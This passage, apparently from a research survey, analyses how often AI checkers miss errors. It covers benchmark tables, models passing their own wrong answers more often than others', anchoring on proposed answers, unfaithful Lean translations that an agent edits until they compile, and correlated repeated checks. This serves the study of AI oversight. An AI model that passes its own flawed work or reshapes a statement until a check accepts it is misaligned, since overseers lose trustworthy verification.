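| Checker | Bad steps passed | Good steps rejected | Flawed solutions passed | Good solutions rejected |
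|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 6% | 6% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 12% | 9% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33% | 5% | 17% | 19% |
| o3 | 38% | 5% | 24% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38% | 5% | 20% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 3% | 41% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 3% | 68% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% | 80% | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90% | 2% | 84% | 2% |

Miss rates for whole solutions are lower because a flawed solution contains about five bad steps on average, and flagging any one of them is enough to reject it. GPT-5 passed 10 of the 158 flawed solutions, which gives a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 11% for its miss rate. The false-alarm rates for whole solutions are less certain because only 42 solutions were good.

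Weaker checkers failed mostly by calling nearly every step correct. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning the gap. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 left out one branch of a proof by cases, and Seed-OSS-36B accepted that too. A checker can find such omissions only by working out what the proof should have contained.

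The checker sometimes rejected a solution without finding the original mistake. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed solutions, but its step verdicts identified the first incorrect step in only about 68% of them. This difference matters only if the pipeline uses the checker's objections to revise the solution.

How many errors the checkers missed also depended on which model wrote the solution. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 served as both generators and checkers, and all three caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily. Claude was the weakest generator of the three, with 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. But GPT-5 and Gemini both missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions, even though GPT-5 wrote more fully correct ones. How often a generator is right is therefore only a rough guide to how subtle its errors are. False alarms also varied by generator. Gemini rejected about 7%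 of the correct steps in its own solutions and 15% of those in GPT-5's.

A checker's performance also depends on its settings. Pandit and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120B at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model writes before it answers. They scored it by the harmonic mean of its success rates on good steps and bad steps, which is low if either rate is low. The score rose from 61 out of 100 at low effort to 75 at high effort.

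Results on easier material do not carry over to harder material. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58 by this measure on ProcessBench, an older test in which a checker must identify the first error in a solution. It scored 2.5 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*, where it found the first error in 2 of the 158 flawed solutions.

### Programs and model checkers

Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey covers 58 studies of checkers that score a model's answers during training. These checkers usually have a reference answer or a set of tests, so their error rates don't transfer directly to a blinded checker. The rates still show how differently program-based and model-based checkers fail.

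Programs that compare answers with an answer key rarely accept a wrong one. On mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they reject 7% to 14% of right answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. Language models more often err by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

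One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Researchers made the wrong answers in this test by corrupting correct ones, and natural errors may be harder to spot.

Unlike answer-matching programs, test suites for code pass many bad outputs. MBPP is a set of short Python tasks, each with a few tests. The original tests pass 15.3% of the programs by base models (models without later training to follow instructions) that a more thorough set of tests rejects. On inspection, only about half of that 15.3% were wrong. If all the programs that failed both sets of tests were wrong, the original tests' false-negative rate is closer to 8%.

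Even for a simple program, the rate depends on which errors the test contains. Xin's audit tested four grading programs on 1,287 answers that were off by one, and three of them rejected every answer. The fourth, the one that accepted 10,001 for 10,000, rejected these answers whenever the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted them whenever it was 10,000 or more. It accepted 16.0% overall, but that figure depends entirely on how many of the right answers in the test were 10,000 or more.

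Some papers report only how often the verdicts are right. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to check their own answers while writing them. With Llama-3.1-70B, 80.0% of the verdicts on first attempts at MATH-500 were right. But 77.0% of those attempts were correct, so a checker that passed everything would have been right almost as often. The false-negative rate could be anything from 0% to 87%, depending on how many of the wrong verdicts were false alarms.

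### Code review and research proposals

Fewer measurements exist beyond mathematics and small programming tasks, largely because bad outputs are harder to identify there. For example, OpenAI's code reviewer handled more than 100,000 external code changes a day in October 2025, but OpenAI has not published a false-negative rate for it.

Trębacz and colleagues describe the trade-off behind its design with a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a possible comment is correct, *S* the cost that a correct comment saves, *V* the cost of having a person verify it, and *F* the harm done by a false alarm. A comment is worth making if

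$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

With *S* = 10, *V* = 1 and *F* = 2, for instance, the reviewer should comment only if it is more than 25% sure. By design, it misses any real bug it suspects with less confidence. For checks used in training, Trębacz and colleagues instead prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible and can tolerate false alarms. The same model could therefore have quite different false-negative rates on the same code, depending on which priority it follows.

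Giving a checker better information can reduce both missed problems and false alarms. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run the code than when it had only the proposed change.

In deployment, the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had written on its own. Authors altered the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% for comments on changes by people. These figures don't give a false-negative rate, because the 64% of changes without a comment are an unknown mix of clean code and missed bugs.

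Trębacz and colleagues also measured how many known bugs the reviewer could find again. It consistently found a larger share of them in human-written code than in code by Codex, which agrees with the mathematics results. But the test used only bugs that an earlier version of the reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, so it left out any that the earlier version had missed. If the earlier version found 300 of 1,000 bugs, and the new one found 90% of those and 20% of the other 700, the test would give a false-negative rate of 10%, but the true rate would be 59%.

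A checker can also grade an answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria that the answer should meet. Gupta and Joshi report that a weak model judge accepted 10.3% of unmet criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science. It rejected 6.8% of met criteria in medicine and 4.4% in science. A panel of frontier models decided which criteria were met, so these rates exclude errors that the judge and the panel share.

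Judging research ideas is harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 69%, so even this model may have done little better than guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, November 2026), and two scored near chance and one below it. *rTaste* (2026), another test of research judgement, cites several more such tests from the same year, so it may soon be easier to assess how well models judge research ideas.

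These scores are not false-negative rates, because a model that picks the better of two proposals never has to decide whether either is good enough, and both may be bad. A model could rank every pair correctly and still pass every bad proposal if its threshold were low enough. The results still suggest that newer models cannot yet be relied on to screen research proposals, even though they are much better at mathematics than the models of 2025.

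### Using a published rate

GPT-4.1 missed 5% of the bad outputs in Rajput and colleagues' test and 80% in *Hard2Verify*. In the first test, it checked a small model's answers to competition problems. In the second, it checked long proofs by frontier models, with a stricter standard and different instructions. Neither number describes GPT-4.1 in general, because a false-negative rate depends on the generator, checker, task and threshold. Changing any of these calls for a new measurement.

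The newest checkers in the blinded mathematics tests date from 2025. Models from late 2026 solve harder problems and are probably better checkers, but the errors they still make may be harder to catch. The published rates could therefore be too high or too low for a pipeline built on these newer models.

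## Errors that the generator and the checker share

A checker can have a high false-negative rate for three reasons. It may pass nearly everything, good or bad. The generator's errors may be hard for any checker to catch. Or the checker may tend to miss the errors that this generator makes, for example because both lack the same knowledge. A stricter threshold helps with the first problem but causes more false alarms, and a better checker helps with the second. Switching to a different checker that is no better overall makes sense only for the third.

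### What shared errors do to a simple checker

Suppose a checker answers a four-option question itself and passes the generator's answer if the two agree. It passes a wrong answer only if it also gets the question wrong and picks the same wrong option. Its false-negative rate is therefore

$$m = w \times s$$

where *w* is the share of the generator's wrong questions that the checker also gets wrong, and *s* is the share of those on which it picks the same wrong option.

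If the checker errs on 20% of questions regardless of the generator's answer, and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options, it passes 0.2 × 1/3, or about 7%, of bad answers. If it errs on half of the questions the generator got wrong, and picks the generator's wrong option in 60% of those cases, it passes 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

The checker's overall accuracy may not show whether it shares the generator's errors. In the table below, the generator and the checker each get 20% of all questions wrong in both cases. When they share errors, the checker errs on 50% of the questions the generator got wrong and 12.5% of those it got right.

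| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate | 6.7% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 12.5% |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| Residual error rate | 2.0% | 7.9% |

When the generator and the checker share errors, the checker's verdicts are slightly more accurate because it raises fewer false alarms, but the share of passed answers that are bad almost quadruples.

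Some questions are hard for every model, and all models tend to choose certain wrong options, so *w* and *s* can be high even if this generator and this checker have nothing special in common. If any other checker would also have passed 30% of these answers, the errors are simply hard to detect.

### Comparing every checker on every generator's errors

Giving the same wrong answers to several checkers can separate the three causes. Suppose one model passes 69% of its own wrong answers, and the other pairings have these rates:

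| | This model's errors | Other models' errors |
|---|---|---|
| **This model as checker** | 69% | 50% |
| **Other models as checkers** | 60% | 40% |

The model passes its own errors more often than other models' errors, but other checkers also find its errors harder to catch. They pass 40% of other models' errors and 60% of this model's, which multiplies the odds of a pass by 2.25. This model passes 50% of other models' errors, or odds of 1 to 1, and multiplying those odds by 2.25 gives an expected pass rate of 69% for its own errors. The difficulty of its errors therefore accounts for the whole increase, and none of it needs to be attributed to dependence. If the model instead passed 87% of its own errors, the odds would be about three times as high as expected, and this *odds ratio* of 3 would measure the dependence.

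Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, used this design in an audit called VeriMap. Six small open models that accept images answered questions from five medical image datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context containing only the image, the question and the answer. A language model labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers, and an expert who checked 100 of these labels agreed with 98.

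On average, the models passed 71.0% of their own wrong answers, largely because they passed most answers, right or wrong. The averages in the paper's comparison of methods imply that they passed about 84% of right answers and 73% of wrong ones, so they barely distinguished the two. The rate is also specific to this kind of material. In a smaller comparison, five models passed wrong answers about medical images 22 to 34 percentage points more often than wrong answers about general images.

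To look for dependence, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge every wrong answer from all six, without saying which model had written it. This produced 122,364 judgements of 20,394 wrong answers. Every pass was a missed error, and the researchers modelled the odds of a pass with a *mixed-effects* regression:

$$\log \text{odds(pass)} = V_{\text{checker}} + G_{\text{generator}} + D_{\text{dataset}} + S_{\text{checker}} \cdot [\text{own answer}] + \text{random effects}$$

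*V* is the checker's general leniency, and *G* is how easily the generator's errors get past checkers. The random effects allow for differences between questions and inputs, and for a checker being more lenient on some questions than others. *S* applies only when a model judges its own answer, and *e<sup>S</sup>* is the odds ratio for its own errors.

| Checker | Odds ratio for its own errors | 95% interval |
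|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06 to 2.62 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11 to 2.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81 to 3.58 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63 to 5.25 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68 to 6.19 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37 to 9.87 |

All six models passed their own errors more often than the checker's leniency and the errors' subtlety would predict. The odds ratios can overstate the effect on average pass rates because they compare the odds on a given question. In a second test, with 1,200 answers, the models passed their own wrong answers 6 to 36 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, with an average gap of about 18 points. MedGemma had the highest odds ratio, but its gap was only 13 points. If 18 points is typical, these models would have passed about half of their own wrong answers even if their checking errors were independent of their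 generating errors.

The crossed design shows that the dependence exists but not what causes it, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. The main possible causes are anchoring on the proposed answer, missing knowledge, a preference for familiar solutions, and shared training data.

### Anchoring on the answer

A checker that *anchors* starts from the proposed answer without examining it critically. If anchoring is the main problem, hiding the answer from the checker should help a lot.

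Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote tests that detected faults in their own code. Each model wrote Python functions, and the researchers kept faulty ones. The model then wrote tests, either in the same session as the faulty code or in a fresh session with only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct version. Tests written in the same session detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written in a fresh session detected about 25%.

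A fresh session did not help if it included the code. Showing the code alongside the description lowered detection by 13 points on average, about as much as staying in the same session. Prompting the model to reason step by step or verify its own tests didn't recover the loss. Tests written with the code in view often triggered the faulty behaviour more than tests written without it, so the problem was probably in the expected results. The models seem to have copied what the code did instead of working out what it should do.

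*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models wrote tests from buggy code, only 2.98% of the tests failed on that code and passed on the fixed version.

Anchoring explains only some of the misses. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the false-negative rate was about 86% with the code in view and about 75% without it. Both rates are high partly because the researchers chose, for each task, the fault that the fewest reference tests exposed.

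A related possibility is that models correct other people's errors but not their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into the model's own reply or into the user's message, and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The "blind spot" is

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in own reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in user's message})}$$

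It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that had no special training in long reasoning.

This figure is a relative gap, so it does not measure how often the model misses either version of the error. A model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message and 21% of errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, and so does a model that recovers from 6% and 2.1%. Tsui also warns that the figure does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in deployment. The errors were inserted, and the model only had to continue its reply, whereas in a self-critique step it is explicitly asked for a verdict.

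The experiment shows that a model can fail to correct an error that it is able to correct. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3%. Training data may be the cause of the blind spot, since typical instruction data contains almost no replies that correct their own mistakes. Training one small model further on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. The blind spot was small or even negative in reasoning models, so it probably matters less for the checkers people use now.

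Tsui also tested errors that the models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in the user's message, as if someone else had made them, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

### Missing knowledge and familiar solutions

Jin and colleagues also had each model answer the questions again in a fresh context, where it could not see its first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the new one matched or was compatible with the original error in 79.0% of cases. In a separate analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, 8.3% became right, 75.7% repeated the error, and 16.0% became a different or unclear error.

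In the simple model above, the second set of figures gives a *w* of about 92% and an *s* of about 83%. A checker that generates its own answer and passes the original when the two agree would then miss 76% of errors. When Jin and colleagues ran such a checker on the full datasets, it passed between 83% and 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset. The ordinary check, in which the checker sees the original answer, missed fewer errors.

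The three experiments measured different things, but in each, removing the answer or its apparent author helped with only about a tenth of the errors. Missing knowledge more naturally explains the rest, because a model that cannot recognise a finding on a scan won't recognise it the second time either. If a model repeats an error when it solves the question again, that doesn't prove it lacks the knowledge, because a fixed habit, such as always choosing the more common diagnosis, would also make it repeat the error.

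The kinds of tasks on which checking helps are further evidence that missing knowledge causes shared errors. Lu and colleagues found that checking improved results most on mathematics and logic puzzles and least on questions that depend on recalling facts. A checker that can't solve a Sudoku puzzle can still confirm that a completed grid follows the rules, whereas confirming a factual answer requires knowing the fact.

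In the same study, strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. This may be partly because they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. An error in Qwen3's final answer has usually survived one self-check already, so a second is less likely to catch it.

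Checkers may also be more likely to accept solutions that resemble their own. Lu and colleagues compared the solutions of 12 models using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The more similar the generator's and checker's solutions were, the more of the generator's wrong answers the checker passed. The correlation doesn't show whether this comes from a preference for a familiar style or from shared mistakes, because two solutions that contain the same mistake will also have similar embeddings.

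A model that simply prefers its own style should favour its right answers as much as its wrong ones. Jin and colleagues tested this with the 1,200 answers mentioned above, half of them right. On average, the models passed their own right answers about 10 points more often than other models' right answers, and their own wrong answers about 18 points more often. The difference of 7.1 points (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0) suggests that a general preference does not fully explain the results. It ranged from 26 points for Gemma to −7 for Phi, and the interval included zero for three of the six models.

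Even the 10-point preference for right answers may have little to do with style. A model that checks its own answer by solving the question again will tend to get the same answer, whether it is right or wrong.

### Errors that models from different companies share

Using a different model as the checker does not fully remove the dependence, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. This rate is the *s* of the simple model.

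On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to an average of 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 open models, where most questions have ten options, average agreement was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. One pair on the Stanford leaderboard agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two models.

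Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 points on the Stanford leaderboard and 7 on the Hugging Face one, after adjustment for accuracy and, for the open models, other features. Sharing a base architecture added another 8 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies and architectures. On the Stanford leaderboard, accuracy mattered more than company, and agreement was about 5 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher.

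With *w* at 50%, switching to a model from another company that lowered *s* from 62% to 60% would reduce the false-negative rate only from 31% to 30%. The switch might also lower *w*, but we can't infer that from how often the models agree when both are wrong. Some of that agreement may even come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing an error.

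Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge and marked the other models' answers against its answers, as the simple checker does. This overstated the accuracy of models that were less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied judges that give verdicts on written answers. They measured the similarity of two models by

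$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often the two would pick the same option and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and one means complete agreement.

Nine judge models marked free-text answers by 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of answers by Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama scored 51%.

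These marks are pass rates for all answers, so they don't directly give a false-negative rate. But if the free-text answers were right as often as the multiple-choice ones, the judge passed at least 51% of the small Qwen model's wrong answers and at least 33% of Llama's.

Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, even when they come from different developers. Shared training data is a plausible explanation, but neither study tested it because the researchers could not examine the data. Goel and colleagues note that showing causation would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, and nobody yet has a good method for that.

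### Whether to use another model family

Lu and colleagues recommend choosing a checker from a different model family than the generator. In their experiments, models improved results least when they checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from other families. As models became better at solving problems, they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from unrelated models.

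The contrast may be somewhat overstated, because a strong model that checks itself has to catch a strong generator's errors, which are harder to catch, while the cross-family averages include many weak generators. VeriMap adjusts for the generator in a regression and still finds an effect, so the advice has some support beyond these averages.

A checker's accuracy matters as well as its model family. Suppose a strong checker from the generator's family errs on 25% of the questions the generator got wrong and, when it errs, picks the generator's wrong option 80% of the time. It misses 20% of the generator's errors. A weak checker from an unrelated family errs on 70% of those questions and, when it errs, picks the generator's wrong option only a third of the time, the rate expected by chance with three wrong options. It misses 23%. If the strong checker errs on 5% of the questions the generator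 got right and the weak one on 35%, the weak checker also raises seven times as many false alarms.

In the study by Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5 missed far fewer of the flawed olympiad proofs than the unrelated Llama-3.3-70B did, even though GPT-5 had written some of those proofs itself.

A checker unrelated to the generator is a sensible default if it is of similar strength, but not if it is much weaker. When the choice is less clear, an operator can run the candidate checkers on the same labelled outputs from the pipeline and compare their false-negative rates at the same false-alarm rate.

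### Asking the checker a narrower question

A model can sometimes check its own work usefully if the check is a different task from generating the answer. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons. A checker can focus on a few claims, look up a source or repeat a calculation to test a specific claim, and investigate points on which several attempts disagree. It can also use a written checklist, including requirements that every attempt overlooked.

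The repair that Jin and colleagues propose, MirageCheck, relies on disagreement in this way. It re-examines only answers that the ordinary check has passed, in three steps, all with the same model:

1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without the original answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image.
2. **Measure.** In a fresh context, the model receives the image and the neutral question, but neither answer, and records what the image shows.
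3. **Bind.** The model receives that record and both answers in random order, and chooses the answer the record supports. The original answer passes only if the model chooses it.

Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average false-negative rate fell from 73% with the ordinary check to 40% with MirageCheck. The best competing method, in which the model describes the image before it reads the answer, missed 59%. (The paper's abstract puts the improvement over that method at 14.6 points, but its table of results gives 19.4.)

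Most of this improvement comes from stricter judgement. MirageCheck can withdraw a pass but never grant one, so false alarms can only rise. The averages imply that the share of right answers passed fell from about 84% to 62%. If we treat the averages as describing a single checker, a stricter threshold alone would have lowered that share to about 55% for the same reduction in missed errors. MirageCheck is therefore somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still rejects more than a third of right answers.

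In a small experiment with the same type of images, five models judged proposed answers about where a marked region lay, for instance in the left or right half of the image. Their verdicts were correct in 48% of attempts with no extra information, 57% when they received the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when they received a true but irrelevant coordinate. So the useful evidence is whatever distinguishes the proposed answer from the alternatives, but these models often failed to use even that.

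### Evidence from outside the model

In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) distinguishes external evidence from independent evidence. A second model's answer is external to the generator, but it may be wrong for the same reasons. Running code or measuring a physical quantity can also give wrong results, but not because a language model misunderstood the question.

Executed tests, retrieved documents and formal proofs can all provide independent evidence. Retrieval should be most valuable for factual questions, where a model checking from memory adds the least. Retrieved evidence stops being independent if the generator used the same document and the document is wrong, or if the generator and the checker misread it in the same way.

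Tests run independently of the model, but their expected results may still depend on it. If the model that misunderstood a task also writes its tests, the code can pass all of them. The experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues suggests writing tests from the task description before any code exists, or in a session that never includes the code. Tests written this way still missed about three quarters of their deliberately difficult faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly finds that deriving expected results from a written specification improves detection but doesn't make the tests reliable, and concludes that people still need to check them.

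With formal proofs, the weak point is the statement of the theorem, which a model often writes by translating an ordinary sentence into the language of the proof checker Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems stated in Lean, lists several ways the translation can go wrong. A missing bracket can change the meaning, or the translator can leave out a condition. Lean's conventions can also cause errors. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers.

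Some of these mistakes become apparent when nobody can prove the theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. If the translation omits the condition that the set is not empty, it is false and cannot be proved. A mistranslation that is still true is more dangerous, because a successful proof gives no sign of the error. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found such statements in a widely used benchmark, where a model that proves an oversimplified version of a problem gets full credit.

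Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often translations into Lean go wrong. They gave 227 university-level statements to an agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and read its error messages. Lean accepted 198 of the translations as well formed. Two model judges rejected 67 of these for not matching the original, and a majority of human reviewers confirmed 54 of the rejections. At least 27% of the accepted translations therefore differed in meaning from the original statements.

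One of the original statements was that a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean translation but doesn't contain the identity.

Feedback from Lean improved the agent's ability to produce well-formed translations more than its ability to produce faithful ones. When error messages were the only tool available, the number of well-formed translations rose from 54 to 203, but the number that the judges also accepted rose only from 45 to 127. An agent that keeps editing a translation until Lean accepts it can change the meaning of the original statement.

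Unfaithful translation is especially harmful when the original contains an error that the check is supposed to find. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) to be unfaithfully translated, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and the translation would not compile until the system corrected the slip. Lean then checked the corrected step instead of the one the student wrote.

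Newer models seem to translate much better. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools. Lean accepted 94% and 96% of their translations, respectively. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, rejected 54 of the accepted translations across both models, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found only four real translation errors among them. Claude Opus 5.5 was therefore reviewing its own work. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted, so the number of errors it missed is unknown.

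When a problem has a single right answer, Lean can expose some bad translations. The system in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tries to prove the same statement with different answers filled in. If two different answers have valid proofs, the statement must be wrong. In total, 46% of the statements had a proof for at least one answer and 5.4% had proofs for two different answers, so roughly one in nine of the proved statements was demonstrably faulty. Two model judges had accepted 17 of the faulty statements as faithful, and both changed their verdicts on all 17 when told that two answers had valid proofs.

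## What repeated checks and panels add

If one check misses 30% of errors, two such checks would together miss 9% and five would miss 0.24%, provided their misses are independent. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* applies this kind of reasoning to its five-pass pipeline. It expects that a few more runs "would very likely catch" a critical error that one run had missed, but it did not measure how often the verifier missed errors.

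Multiplying the checks' miss rates is correct only if every error is equally likely to pass. If some errors are harder to notice than others, the second check helps less than the first.

### The rate after several checks

Let *α* be the chance that a particular error passes one check. If the checker's verdicts on that error are otherwise independent, the error passes *k* checks with probability *α<sup>k</sup>*. The false-negative rate of a pipeline that requires *k* passes is the average of this over all errors:

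$$m_k = \text{average of } \alpha^k$$

Suppose half of the errors pass a check 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. One check misses 30% on average. Two checks miss 1% of the first group and 25% of the second, or 13% overall. Five checks miss 1.6%, more than six times the 0.24% expected if the checks' misses were independent.

For two checks, the average of *α*² equals the square of the mean plus the variance of *α*. In terms of the correlation *ρ* between two verdicts on the same error, this is

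$$m_2 = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m), \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{variance of } \alpha}{m(1-m)}$$

where *m* is the false-negative rate of one check. The correlation is 0 if all errors are equally hard to notice, and 1 if each error either always passes or never does. With *m* and *ρ* both at 0.3, two checks miss 0.09 + 0.063, or 15.3%.

With more than two checks, the result depends on the whole distribution of *α*. Han, in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, uses the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, which gives

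$$m_k = \prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{u+j}{u+v+j}, \qquad u = m\left(\tfrac{1}{\rho}-1\right), \quad v = (1-m)\left(\tfrac{1}{\rho}-1\right)$$

With the same values of *m* and *ρ*, *u* is 0.7 and *v* is about 1.63.

| Checks | Errors missed if independent | Errors missed with correlation 0.3 | Share of remaining errors that the last check passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 15.3% | 51% |
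| 3 | 2.7% | 9.5% | 62% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.9% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 86% |

Assuming that repeated checks miss errors independently understates the missed errors about twentyfold after five checks and about 3,000-fold after ten. Han reports nearly the same ratios for the residual error rate when half of all outputs are bad and the checker raises no false alarms.

The last column shows why. Each check removes mostly the errors that are easiest to notice, so the errors that reach later checks are harder on average, even though the checker itself has not become worse. Getting the false-negative rate below 0.1% would take six checks if they were independent, but about 65 with this correlation.

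Some errors may pass every check, perhaps because the checker lacks the knowledge to notice them. If 10% of errors always pass, no number of checks can bring the false-negative rate below 10%. With a generator that is wrong half the time, at least 9.1% of the passed outputs will then be bad. Rajput and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit would apply to a system that trains on the outputs its checker accepts, but they could not test this with real models.

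### How false alarms can make further checks harmful

The figures so far assume that good outputs always pass. If they don't, each extra check removes some good outputs as well as bad ones, and the residual error rate can start to rise.

Han gives an example in which half the outputs are bad. On average, one check passes 30% of the bad outputs and 67% of the good ones, but the chance of passing varies among the outputs in each group. The share of passed outputs that are good rises from 69.0% after one check to 78.7% after five, then falls to 75.1% after ten and 62.3% after twenty.

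The reversal depends on which outputs remain after each check. In this example, a fair number of bad outputs are almost certain to pass, but few good ones are. The fifth check still helps slightly, passing 75.0% of the good outputs that reach it and 74.2% of the bad ones. The sixth does harm, passing 76.5% of the remaining good outputs and 77.7% of the remaining bad ones. By the fifth check, the pipeline has also rejected 82% of its good outputs.

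If a pipeline regenerates rejected outputs, false alarms still raise the residual error rate when the attempts are alike, because retrying doesn't lower it. Han, by contrast, suggests that the only effect of false alarms in such a pipeline is extra attempts.

Han tested these theoretical results only on simulated data. In one test, a model fitted to eight verdicts on each of 4,000 simulated errors predicted that 95.4% of outputs passing five checks would be good, and the true figure was 95.3%. The simulation used the same kind of distribution as the theory, so the match shows that the fitting method works but doesn't show whether real checkers follow that distribution. The theory also assumes that each error has the same *α* on every check, which is reasonable for repeated runs of one model but only a rough approximation for a panel of different models.

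### Estimating the correlation from two verdicts

An operator can estimate *ρ* by collecting known errors and running the checker twice on each. The errors should come from the pipeline's own generator, since errors from other sources may be easier or harder to notice. The second run's input should not include the first verdict. Han adapts this method from work on voting, including *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026).

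Suppose the results for 100 known errors are:

| | Second check passes | Second check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First check passes** | 15 | 15 |
| **First check rejects** | 15 | 55 |

The checker passed errors in 60 of its 200 verdicts, so *m* is 0.30. Both checks passed 15 of the 100 errors, so *m*<sub>2</sub> is 0.15. The estimate is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{m_2 - m^2}{m(1-m)} = \frac{0.15 - 0.09}{0.21} \approx 0.29$$

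With only 100 errors, the 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.49. With 1,000 errors in the same proportions, it would run from about 0.22 to 0.35.

Two verdicts per error measure what a second check adds, but give little information about what a fifth or tenth would add. Suppose that 11.4% of errors always pass and the rest pass each check 21% of the time. One check then misses 30% of errors and two miss 15.3%, the same as in the earlier table, so two verdicts per error can't distinguish this case from the one in the table. But five checks miss 11.4% instead of 4.9%, and ten still miss 11.4%.

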